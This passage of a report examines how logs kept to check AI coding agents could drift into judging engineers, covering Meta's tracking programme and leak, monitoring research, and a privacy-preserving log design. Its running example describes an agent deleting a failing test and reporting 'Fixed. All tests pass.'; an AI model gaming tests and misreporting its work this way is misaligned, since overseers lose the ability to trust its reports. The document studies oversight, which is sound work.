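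The messages from abroad also raised a question under European law. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, argued that employees had written the messages to do their jobs, and that training an AI model on them was incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish data-protection authority that neither European employees' data nor the recording of screens was part of the tool's "primary purpose". That defence is weak because the GDPR also covers personal data that a company collects incidentally.

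One employee used Claude to analyse MCI's own log files, and others repeated the analysis with the same result. Their results indicated that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data-security software, giving MCI access to code changes, web addresses, copied text and the times each computer went to sleep and woke up. They also indicated that MCI stored this data unencrypted. Arnold called the employee's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss specific claims. The post later disappeared, and he would not say whether Meta had removed it.

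If the analysis was right, Meta was using security software to gather examples for its models, which is a case of function creep. Companies install such software to catch people like Linwei Ding, who copied Google's confidential documents. Records of when a computer sleeps and wakes would teach a model very little about dropdown menus, but they would show a manager fairly well when each person worked.

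### The petition, the exposure and the suspension

More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against MCI in May, and the number later passed 1,800. They objected to the recording and warned Meta that collecting so much data could lead to breaches and unauthorised disclosure. Some also complained about the software's data use, which used up a few people's monthly home internet allowance within days.

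Meta made concessions in early June. Stephane Kasriel, a vice-president in its AI division, told staff in a memo that they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, as The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports. Some employees, including remote workers with slow connections, could also ask for a full exemption, according to DIGIT. The memo announced further data-protection measures (heise's *After protests*). A pause only helps when employees can predict that something private will come up, so it works for someone about to book a medical appointment but not for someone whose colleague unexpectedly messages them about an illness.

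The breach that the petitioners had warned about came less than three weeks later. According to Ticong (2026), in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, Meta discovered on 18 June that employees who didn't need MCI's data could open it, and closed the gap within four hours. The fix failed, and on 22 June a Meta engineer issued a security notice saying that 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone in the company. The tables included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data", according to internal documents quoted by WIRED.

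The notice did not explain its reference to performance data, which looks alarming given Stone's promise in April. The software recorded screens and messages, so it may simply have captured managers writing appraisals. That would be a serious leak, but it would not mean Meta had used MCI to assess anyone. The prompts are easier to interpret. If an engineer had typed instructions to a coding agent, colleagues could have read the same words that a safety reviewer finds in the agent's log.

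Quartz (2026) reports that Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale where 0 is the most serious. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly looked at the data. One furious employee agreed there was no sign of malicious access, but complained that Meta had not locked down the data as promised. Bosworth admitted to staff that the programme had not met the standards set in its privacy review.

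On the same day, Meta suspended MCI. It told the press before it told its employees, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some computers were still sending data that afternoon. Kasriel said that Meta would restart the programme only when it was confident it could protect the data.

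By mid-September 2026 Meta had neither restarted MCI nor cancelled it. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that taking part would be optional if the programme came back. Meta had not explained what it did with the data it already held, or said whether it had trained any model on that data, so nobody outside the company can check the promise that the data would be used for no other purpose.

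In July, 26 employees sued Meta in California, alleging that it used AI and keystroke monitoring to choose people for the layoffs and singled out those on medical or parental leave (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). Someone on leave types nothing, so a system that equated typing with work would rate them badly. Meta maintains that such decisions are "made by people" (Tilo, 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*), but people can consult a system's scores before they decide.

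The allegations are unproven. Even if a court accepts that Meta used keystroke data, the data may not have come from MCI, which had been running for only about a month when the layoffs began on 20 May. If the data did come from MCI, Meta broke its promise almost immediately.

The MCI case already shows that efforts to improve AI can lead a company to record its staff in great detail, and that a company can accidentally break a promise about who will see the data through a mistake in access settings. It doesn't show how a safety programme drifts into judging engineers, because MCI was never a safety programme.

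### Five stages of drift

The three cases suggest how a company that keeps a log to check agents could come to use it against the engineers who work with them. The process has five stages, described here for Brandt's employer.

1. **Identity is kept because it is easy.** The log includes Brandt's name simply because Brandt signed in.
2. **Access widens.** An administrator gives a second team permission to read the logs, or someone builds a dashboard from them and shares the link.
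3. **A manager asks a new question.** The manager wants to know which engineers' sessions fail most often.
4. **The answer enters a decision.** The manager is unsure about Brandt's rating and consults the dashboard.
5. **The new use is written into policy.** Next year's appraisal guidelines tell all managers to consult it, because some of them already do.

The table shows how much of this is on record in each case.

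| Stage | Productivity Score | Ranking by AI use | Model Capability Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity is kept | Documented: names shown by default until December 2020 | Documented: logins and tokens counted for each person | Partly: Meta said it separated identities, but the data included private conversations |
| Access widens | Not documented at any customer | Documented at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard | Documented, through a security failure |
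| A manager asks a new question | Feared, not documented | Documented at Coinbase and Accenture | Not documented |
| The answer enters a decision | Not documented | Documented at Coinbase, where it led to dismissals | Alleged in a lawsuit, unproven |
| The use becomes policy | No: Microsoft removed the names | Documented at Accenture; Shopify and Meta added AI use to reviews, but not necessarily usage data | No: Meta promised the opposite |

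No single company is known to have passed through all five, and the order can vary. Armstrong first ordered staff to sign up, then asked who had not. Lütke announced a policy before there was any public sign that Shopify had been comparing employees' use of AI. Neither case is function creep in Koops's sense, because staff could see what the executives were doing and object to it, even if objecting was unwise.

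The middle stages are the hardest for outsiders to see. A journalist can obtain a list of names shown on a screen or a policy set out in a memo, but a manager who thinks less of Brandt after looking at a chart leaves no document behind. Coinbase's third and fourth stages are public only because its chief executive chose to talk about them.

There is no public case of an AI company using a safety-monitoring log to judge its staff. This may be because companies keep these logs away from managers, or because managers have easier sources, such as usage reports already sorted by name. The monitoring is also so new that companies have had little time to start using the logs for other purposes.

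The lack of public reports is weak evidence that managers haven't used internal logs to judge engineers. Outsiders can't see who opens those logs, and many employees of AI companies have signed confidentiality agreements. An engineer who gets a poor rating is told about missed deadlines or careless work, and may never find out that the manager had read the logs.

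## Experiments and surveys on how monitoring affects workers

An engineer who suspects that managers read the logs may work differently even if no manager reads them. Researchers have studied how workers respond to electronic monitoring since the 1980s, often in call centres and laboratories. On average, monitored workers are slightly more stressed and at most slightly more productive. Far fewer studies compare the effects of monitoring for different purposes, the comparison that matters most to someone like Brandt.

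### Stress, satisfaction and performance in two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines many studies to estimate an average effect. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*. The second paper is a draft, so its figures may differ from those published later.

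Both give their results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. In a company that monitors half of its workers, a small correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress would mean that about 54 in every 100 monitored workers are more stressed than the company's median worker, compared with 46 in every 100 unmonitored workers.

| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Above the median, per 100 monitored and per 100 unmonitored workers | Ravid and colleagues |
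|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 | 54 and 46 | 0.19 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | 46 and 54 | −0.02 |
| Performance | −0.01 | 50 and 50 | 0.05 |
| Misconduct | 0.09 | 54 and 46 | No separate figure |

Monitoring harms the average worker only slightly, but it doesn't make people much more productive either. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and how well people performed their main task, but Siegel and colleagues did not. The two teams included different studies. For example, Siegel and colleagues left out research on hand-washing in hospitals because hand-washing is a single well-defined act, unlike most jobs.

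The figure for misconduct, which includes wasting time online and mistreating colleagues, is surprising because employers often introduce monitoring to prevent misconduct. But the figure comes from only 11 samples, and some of the studies only asked people how they were monitored and how they behaved. Employers may also monitor more closely where staff already misbehave.

Effects vary widely around these averages. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, the true effect on stress varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with lower stress in roughly a quarter of settings. The correlation with stress was 0.16 in real workplaces and zero in laboratories, perhaps because students are monitored there for only half an hour and the results don't affect their careers.

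Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, long before coding agents. Call-centre work is also highly standardised, whereas two engineers may spend the same day on different problems. The figures are therefore a rough guide to how engineers would react.

### Purpose, targets and openness

Ravid and colleagues sorted studies by the purpose employers or experimenters gave for the monitoring. In the table below, "attitudes" combines measures such as job satisfaction, commitment and whether people thought they were treated fairly. An asterisk marks a correlation whose 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) excludes zero.

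| Stated purpose | Attitudes | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging performance, preventing losses or raising profit | −0.20* | 0.05 | 0.15* |
| Helping workers to develop | 0.20 | Too few studies | No studies |
| Administration or safety | 0.05* | 0.16* | 0.16 |
| None given | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.19* |

Monitoring for administration or safety is the category closest to system monitoring. It includes filming people to understand how a job is done, which resembles a safety reviewer's use of Brandt's log. Workers' attitudes were slightly better with this kind of monitoring than with none, and clearly worse when the purpose was to judge them. The confidence intervals for the two purposes don't overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

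This is encouraging for a company that wants to separate the two kinds of monitoring, but the evidence is limited. The figure for attitudes to administrative and safety monitoring rests on three samples with 771 people. The studies also differed in more than their stated purpose, so other differences, such as the type of job, may explain part of the gap. The category still consists of recording people, and it includes police body cameras, which can get an officer into trouble.

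Siegel and colleagues also looked at whether the effects of monitoring depended on its purpose, but couldn't establish that they did. They had too few studies of monitoring for workers' development to estimate its effect on satisfaction or stress, and the differences between the other purposes were too uncertain to interpret.

The correlations varied more clearly with how employers used the data. Where monitoring came with performance targets, its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.25, compared with −0.08 where it didn't. Where the system gave workers feedback, the correlation was −0.31, compared with −0.10 where it didn't. In the imaginary company, −0.31 would mean that 37 in 100 monitored workers were more satisfied than the median worker, compared with 63 in 100 unmonitored workers. Monitoring's correlation with stress was also higher with feedback (0.27) than without it (−0.02).

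This should worry anyone who wants to use agents' logs to coach engineers, as Hou and colleagues proposed. Ravid and colleagues' figure for developmental monitoring looks favourable, but it comes from three samples and has a confidence interval of −0.26 to 0.61, so coaching could please engineers or annoy them. A company that reads the logs only to correct its agents has no reason to give engineers targets or feedback.

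Ravid and colleagues concluded that organisations which monitor more transparently and less invasively can expect better attitudes from their workers. That is a reason to tell staff what a log contains, but telling them doesn't make the log harmless. Ravid and colleagues also concluded that people tend to find monitoring stressful whatever its characteristics, although their interval for the effect of administrative and safety monitoring on stress just includes zero.

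### Surveillance by AI or by a person

AI companies increasingly use AI to read their agents' logs, since no team of people could read millions of sessions. Engineers might find this either less or more intrusive than having a person read them. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on the question.

In one experiment, 157 students on a video call worked in groups to think up themes for a theme park, while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored them. The feed was an account the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received the same complaint that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park. Those under AI surveillance produced 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for those under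 human surveillance, and 31% of them criticised the surveillance afterwards, compared with 7%. In a second version with 117 participants, which made the two conditions more alike, the gap was smaller, with 6.2 ideas under AI surveillance and 7.7 under human surveillance.

The last experiment addresses the purpose of monitoring more directly. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales, where either an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls. They told half the participants that the analysis was to evaluate them and the other half that it was to give them feedback for their development. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they would want to quit.

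| Who analyses the calls | To evaluate | To help the worker develop |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Person | 4.92 | 4.55 |

The purpose of the monitoring made more difference than who or what did it. When an algorithm did the monitoring, a developmental purpose lowered participants' wish to quit by 0.86 points, about half a standard deviation. But the participants only imagined the job, and had no reason to doubt what the researchers told them about it. Engineers who have seen company policies change might be less trusting.

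By contrast, participants in five experiments reported in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they expected to feel less judged. The two sets of results are compatible if people dislike being evaluated by an algorithm but prefer it to a human watching them when nothing depends on the result. Raveendhran and Fast distinguish tracking that people experience as information from tracking that they experience as control. For Brandt, an AI reviewer that looked only for deleted tests might be less unpleasant than a human one, provided that it didn't pass Brandt's name to anyone.

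### Cheating under surveillance

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that monitored ones were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and steal office equipment. Employers may monitor unreliable staff more, so the researchers then ran an experiment to test whether monitoring was the cause. They gave 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those who thought they were under surveillance cheated more.

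Their explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. In accompanying surveys, monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for the participants' actions. Treating people fairly reduced the effect. Monitored participants cheated less if the administrator was respectful and paid the promised reward.

The article is a summary for managers and gives the direction of these effects but not their size. It also acknowledges that monitoring can deter specific offences, such as theft by restaurant staff, when it is targeted and someone acts on what it detects. This is consistent with the finding that American truck drivers followed the limits on their hours more strictly once a device recorded those hours, but drove less safely. An AI company could therefore benefit from recording every access to a model's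 weights but get poor results from recording everything its engineers do.

### Hiding reliance on AI from an evaluator

The experiment closest to Brandt's situation varied who could see a worker's use of AI while keeping the task the same. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online job market, to sort 50 blurred pictures into categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Workers chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation, and could switch their answer if the two differed. All the workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that a human-resources specialist's assessment would help decide who was offered the same job again at double the pay.

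Almog divided the workers at random into three groups of about 150:

- For one group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct.
- For another, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- For the remaining group, the specialist saw the same two figures, and workers learned that the specialist had been assured of their good record.

Workers whose AI use was private switched in 30.5% of cases. Making the switches visible cut this to 26.2% and lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%, or between one and two more mistakes per 50 pictures. Switching less harmed the workers' own chances because the specialist had been told, as the workers knew, to judge them only on how accurate they would be in the same AI-assisted task. The reassurance about their record made no difference.

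A simple model in the paper explains why visibility reduces accuracy. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the worker's own. A worker who expects evaluators to disapprove of relying on AI switches only if the difference is larger than the amount of accuracy the worker would give up to avoid looking dependent. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right and the worker would give up 10 percentage points, the worker switches only when less than 75% sure of the original answer. A worker who is 80% sure therefore keeps that answer, even though it is more likely to be wrong than the AI's.

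The model also covers employers who reward the use of AI, for whom λ is negative. The threshold then rises above κ, and workers accept advice that is worse than their own judgement, so accuracy falls here too. Engineers might therefore rely on agents too much if their company has a leaderboard of token use, and too little if they expect their manager to count their requests for help.

Almog later tested whether the freelancers were right to worry by having some of them rate each other, with their own pay depending partly on how accurate their eventual partner was. They marked people down slightly more for following the AI three more times than for giving one wrong answer. In a separate part of the study, workers could choose one quality for their employer to praise in public feedback. Those whose feedback would disclose their AI use were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their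 own judgement, but Almog had reminded them that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers, which may have influenced the choice. About 30% asked for their AI use to be left out, and Almog then removed it for everyone.

The experiment shows that people will do worse work to control how a record makes them look. If engineers do the same, a safety reviewer who reads the logs will get a distorted view of how people use agents. However, sorting pictures for half an hour is much simpler than maintaining software, and these workers knew that the evaluator could influence whether they were rehired.

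### What managers, officials and campaigners report

The experiments measure reactions to monitoring, while surveys give some idea of how common it is. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers.

| Share of managers whose firms have such tools | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
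|---|---|---|---|
| Any tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Monitoring | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

In the four European countries, nearly twice as many firms have software to monitor workers as to evaluate them. In the United States the two are equally common. Some European firms apparently collect data on workers without letting software evaluate them, though managers can still use the data to do so. The definition includes ordinary scheduling programs, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that nine in ten American firms spy on their staff.

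The managers were mostly pleased with these tools, and 60% thought their own decisions had improved. Yet nearly two-thirds of those who used them reported at least one problem. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), decisions whose logic they couldn't follow (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). According to the managers, almost two-thirds of firms had consulted workers or their representatives, though workers might give a different account.

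Workers report less monitoring than managers do. California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026) cites a 2024 national survey in which just over 68% of US workers said they experienced some form of electronic monitoring. The two surveys asked different questions, and some workers may not know what their employer records.

*Digital Surveillance*, a September 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examines how digital surveillance affects workers. The senior minority member of the House committee on education and the workforce requested the work. GAO did not survey workers itself but drew on 122 studies and on interviews with 11 organisations: six research bodies, three advocacy groups and two trade associations.

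Seven of the 11 organisations told GAO that employers could misuse monitoring tools by using them for purposes they weren't designed for. The trade associations, which might be expected to defend employers, said that most of the tools were meant for safety and security and could measure productivity badly. GAO doesn't estimate how often this function creep happens. All 11 organisations said that employers could misread productivity data, for instance by ignoring time that people spend reading, thinking or helping a colleague. Seven organisations and six studies linked employers' lack of openness, for example about who has access to the data, with stress or other harm to mental health.

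An earlier review, GAO's *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), summarised 217 public comments that the White House had collected in 2023. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank, called the review one-sided and said it buried the benefits of workplace technology. People who write to the government about surveillance probably feel more strongly about it than most, so the comments are a poor guide to what is typical. The later review, from 2025, gives benefits and harms more equal space.

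*Bossware Comes to California*, published in October 2026 by a coalition of research and labour organisations, is based on the experiences of 25 Californian workers. Lansing (2026) reports in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* that they came from industries including health care, warehousing, cleaning and software engineering. The report describes monitoring as widespread and often secret, and calls for workers to have the right to see their data and appeal against decisions. It includes accounts of people who lost their jobs and couldn't find out whom to ask about it. The workers' accounts can show that such things happen but not how often, and only some of the 25 worked in software.

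### Monitoring that helps workers

Some monitoring protects the people it records. Of the 36 studies of physical health and safety that GAO reviewed, 13 found that monitoring could reduce the risk of injury, while four found that it increased the risk. Wristbands can detect unsafe movements on building sites, and sensors in a steering wheel can tell when a driver is getting sleepy. Many hotel housekeepers have faced harassment by guests, and a union official quoted by GAO mentioned panic buttons that use GPS to record a housekeeper's location and summon hotel security when she wants help. The injuries that organisations described to GAO came mainly from employers using monitoring to track productivity and push people to work faster.

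Monitoring can also improve work. *The Invisible Eye* reports on field studies in which more frequent electronic assessment was associated with better performance, including higher-quality calls. Siegel and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a target to meet. Call quality and fuel use measure what the employer wants fairly directly, but an engineer's prompts and retries do not. Workers can satisfy a poor measure without doing anything useful; GAO, for example, mentions people who jiggled a computer mouse to look busy.

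### Testing whether engineers believe a promise about logs

None of the experiments described above told people that a record of their work would be used only to judge a machine. Even when Schlund and Zitek described the monitoring as developmental, the software was still assessing the worker. The experiments also didn't test whether people would believe such a promise from a real employer. The petition at Meta doesn't answer that question, because staff there objected to the recording itself, whatever they thought of the company's promise.

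An experiment could test the promise directly. Engineers would all use the same coding agent, and the company would keep the same log of every session. Researchers would assign them at random to one of three groups, which differ in what they are told:

| Group | What the engineers are told about the log |
|---|---|
| Promise | The company will use it only to find and correct faults in the agent |
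| Promise and restricted access | The same, and managers cannot open it because someone the engineers chose controls access |
| Appraisal | The company will use it to correct the agent, and managers may use it to assess engineers |

Researchers studying trust in logs would have to tell engineers the truth, because engineers who discovered a deception would have good reason to disbelieve the next promise. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment that did use deception, in which a company misled 768 telemarketing staff about how closely it was checking their calls. It would also be unfair to put some permanent employees' appraisals at risk for research. Researchers could instead hire experienced engineers on contracts of a few months, as Almog did with freelancers for a shorter job, and make the offer of further work depend on a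 manager's assessment.

The researchers would measure belief by privately asking engineers how likely they thought a manager was to read their sessions. They could measure behaviour by counting how often engineers asked the agent to explain code they didn't understand, how often they stopped an agent that was making a mistake, and how many of its faults they reported. They would also need to check whether engineers had switched to tools the company didn't log. Outside researchers should do the counting and give the company only totals for each group, or the experiment would itself become developer monitoring.

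If engineers in the promise group doubted the promise and asked as few questions as those in the appraisal group, the promise would have failed. If they believed it and still asked as few, something other than fear of managers probably held them back. Any difference between the promise group and the restricted-access group would show how much a company gains by giving up its ability to look.

The experiment would need about 1,200 engineers, 400 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the average ones in the meta-analyses. It would need only about 60 in each group if the effect were as large as the one Schlund and Zitek found when they changed the purpose of an algorithm's surveillance. The experiment should also last for months, because the workplace studies found an effect on stress that the laboratory studies did not, and because engineers may need time to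 see whether the company keeps its word.

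## How to keep the two kinds of monitoring apart

An AI company can restrict who reads its logs without waiting for such an experiment. The design below follows a session from recording to deletion in seven steps. Each step blocks a stage in the drift from checking agents to judging engineers, and for each step someone has the power to undo it. Most of the steps have precedents in computer security or aviation, but the combination is a proposal.

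| Step | Stage of drift it blocks | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | The new use becomes policy | The company and the staff's representatives, who must both agree to a change |
| Removal of unneeded fields | The log includes identity because that is easy | The company's data-protection officer |
| Coded identity | The log includes identity because that is easy | A gatekeeper outside the engineers' management |
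| Automated review | Access widens | The safety team, which sets the search rules but can't browse |
| Human review without names | A manager asks a new question | Reviewers from other teams |
| Gate for re-identification | The answer enters a decision | The gatekeeper |
| Expiry | Access widens to old records | Nobody, because deletion is automatic |

### A written purpose and a shorter record

The company should write down why it keeps logs before Brandt types anything. "To improve quality and productivity" is too vague, because it would allow a manager to chart failed sessions by engineer. A better version would be: "We record agent sessions to find and correct faults in our agents. We do not use them to assess, rank, discipline or dismiss anyone." Any change to this statement should need the agreement of the staff's representatives, because management may otherwise drop the promise when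 it next issues appraisal guidelines.

When Brandt's session ends, software removes or blurs whatever a reviewer doesn't need.

| Field | What the tool records | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's identity | t.brandt | D-4827 |
| Time | Tuesday 10 November 2026, 21:47 to 21:56 | Week of 9 November; lasted 9 minutes |
| Instruction | "The date test is failing. Please fix it." | Unchanged |
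| Agent's actions | Test runs, edit and deletion, with file names | The same actions in the same order, with "test file 1" and "code file 1" |
| Result | "Fixed. All tests pass." | Unchanged |

The software should remove the exact times last, because it may need them to match records from different sources, as Hou and colleagues' tool did. Once they are removed, the reviewer can't tell that Brandt was working late.

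The French data-protection authority, CNIL, gives similar advice on web filters, which check the pages that employees visit for malicious code. Its *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026) advises employers to keep the content of web traffic only if the filter finds malicious code in it, and not to decrypt traffic to low-risk sites that may reveal private matters, such as those of banks and health services. An AI company could likewise delete the text of most sessions quickly, and exclude from monitoring those in which an engineer asks an agent for help with a medical claim or a complaint about a manager.

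Brandt's teammates could still recognise the cleaned record from the date test, so the reviewers should come from other teams.

### A code instead of a name

The software produces the code D-4827 by combining Brandt's name with a secret number, so someone with only a staff list can't reverse it. A gatekeeper holds the secret, much as a captain chosen by the pilots' union does for an airline's flight data. Engineers should choose the gatekeeper, who shouldn't manage any of them or work in human resources. The people who run the log servers shouldn't have the secret either.

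The code should change every four weeks, so that a reviewer can link one person's sessions within that period but can't put together a year of their work.

Companies in Germany also have a legal reason to use codes. Bitkom's *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry association, explains that a company relying on its legitimate interests may process personal data only if this is strictly necessary. It warns that companies may often fail this test because anonymised or pseudonymised data would work equally well. A company that shows reviewers names they don't need may therefore have no legal ground for doing so.

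Replacing names with codes won't stop a determined reviewer, who could still identify someone by matching a session with the history of code changes. But the reviewer would have to break a rule deliberately to do that, whereas they would see a name at the top of the page without trying.

### Sixty sessions out of 30,000

Suppose the company has 300 engineers, who produce 30,000 agent sessions a week, and software checks every session. A simple rule, such as one that looks for tests deleted after a failed run, would catch Brandt's session. For subtler faults, the company could have an AI model read the sessions. Both checks should look for things that agents do, because looking for vague instructions or repeated requests would mostly find engineers to criticise.

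Suppose that the software flags 0.2% of sessions, and that reviewers need to know who the engineer was in one in six of those.

- Flagged sessions: 0.2% of 30,000 is 60.
- Identities revealed: one-sixth of 60 is 10.
- Share of all sessions: 10 in 30,000 is one in 3,000.

If each flagged session takes 15 minutes to read, reviewers need 15 hours a week to read all 60. Nobody needs to know whose the other 29,940 sessions were.

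Ten identities a week still add up to 520 a year, an average of 1.7 for each engineer. If the look-ups fell at random, more than four in five engineers would have at least one during the year. The company therefore can't hold a look-up against anyone, and it should tell its staff to expect one. The number of look-ups also depends heavily on how many sessions the software flags. If it flagged 2% of sessions, reviewers would read 600 a week and the gatekeeper would look up 100 identities.

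A low rate protects privacy, but it may also mean the software misses a lot. To check, reviewers could read a random sample of unflagged sessions, again without names. If they read 60 a week for ten weeks and found no serious fault in any of the 600, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of unflagged sessions contained one. That could still be as many as 150 sessions a week, so the company should keep sampling.

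### The gate and the deletion date

The reviewer who opens D-4827's session sees the deleted test and the false message, but doesn't know whether the engineer had told the agent in an earlier session that the test was obsolete. The reviewer sends the gatekeeper the engineer's code, the question and the reason for asking. The gatekeeper looks up the name, asks Brandt, and replies, "The engineer did not ask for the deletion and had not noticed it."

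The company can now treat the deletion as the agent's fault and stop agents from deleting test files. Brandt, who thought the date code was working, can restore the test. If Brandt also mentions being exhausted after a month of late nights, the gatekeeper leaves that out of the reply. The reviewers learn none of the ten identities that the gatekeeper learns that week.

Software could avoid many of these look-ups by sending the reviewer's question to the person behind D-4827 and returning the answer under the same code. The gatekeeper would then have to step in only when nobody replied.

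Eventually the company deletes the session. CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), a recommendation on security logs, suggests keeping them for between six months and a year. CNIL considers this long enough to detect most attacks, and warns that larger stores of data are more likely to attract hackers or be diverted to other purposes. The recommendation concerns records of who has opened or changed personal data, so it applies to most agent logs only by analogy. A company that mainly wants to correct its agents can delete much of the data sooner, for example on this schedule:

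| Record | Deleted after |
|---|---|
| Text of unflagged sessions | 30 days |
| The secret used for each four-week set of codes | 90 days |
| Flagged sessions, without names | 6 months |
| Record of who opened which session | 1 year |

Once the secret is gone, even the gatekeeper can't calculate who D-4827 was. Deletion has a drawback, because the company may not recognise a rare and dangerous behaviour until a year after it first occurred. It can reduce the loss by turning unusual sessions into test cases, with the engineer's instruction rewritten. If a lawsuit requires it to preserve evidence, it should exempt only the relevant sessions from deletion.

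### Why a minimum group size is not enough

Managers will still want to know how much their teams use agents. The company could give them averages for groups of at least five people, a common minimum. Suppose a team of eight averages 42 sessions per person in one week. One person leaves, and the remaining seven average 40 the next week. Both groups are large enough to report.

- Total for eight people: 8 × 42 = 336.
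- Total for seven people: 7 × 40 = 280.
- Difference: 336 − 280 = 56.

If the others' use is unchanged, the person who left ran 56 sessions, but this is only an estimate because their use will vary a little. A manager who can choose the groups doesn't need to wait for anyone to leave. They can request the same week's average for the whole team and for the team without Brandt, then calculate Brandt's sessions exactly.

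One remedy is for the company to set the reporting groups for the year and let nobody request others, so the manager can't leave Brandt out. This doesn't help when someone really leaves, because the team's total still falls from 336 to 280 even if the leaver stays on the list with no sessions. The company should therefore report small teams only as part of a larger department, or withhold a team's figures until at least five people have joined or left.

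Another remedy is to add noise, a random positive or negative number, to each total before anyone sees it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 sessions, the error in the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of about 28. The manager's estimate of 56 could then be wrong by 50 in either direction. The team's average would typically be wrong by only 2.5 sessions a person, which is accurate enough for planning. The software must store each noisy total and show the same one every time. Otherwise the manager could request it 100 times and average the results, which would remove most of the noise.

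Differential privacy is a stricter form of this idea. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result:

P(result with Brandt's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Brandt's data)

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, including or excluding Brandt can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. To achieve this for a single weekly total, the company could count at most 200 sessions per engineer and add noise with a standard deviation of about 283. The noise would change the company's total of 30,000 by about 1%, but it would make the eight-person team's total of 336 meaningless, so the company couldn't publish useful weekly figures for a team that small.

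### Grouped summaries with Clio

Totals don't show what engineers use agents for, or which tasks go wrong. A company could find out without reading individual sessions by using a system like Anthropic's Clio, which summarises large numbers of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. An AI model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
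2. Software puts conversations with similar answers into groups.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. Analyzing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. Coding sessions are often much longer than chats, so they would cost more to analyze, but cost is still unlikely to justify having people read them all.

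Anthropic has used this kind of analysis on its own staff's work, and in December 2025 it published results from 200,000 internal Claude Code sessions, broken down by team. The security team, for example, used Claude Code mainly to understand code (48.9% of its use). A manager could learn from these results where better tools or documentation would help, without seeing anyone's sessions. But if a team had only three members, the manager could infer a good deal about each of them from the team's figures.

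Clio's protections depend on how a company uses it. When Anthropic looks for people who misuse its public chatbot, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. An AI company could run the same software on its engineers' sessions with or without these protections, so Brandt can't judge how well the engineers' privacy is protected just from a statement that the company uses "a privacy-preserving tool". Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, so a company would still need to search individual sessions for those.

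In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies with the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The researchers received only grouped results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results and failed. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

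The appendix also shows how subtraction can reveal a withheld category. If a report on 100 conversations shows that 70% involved low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining conversation must have involved high frustration, even though the system withheld that category because it was too small.

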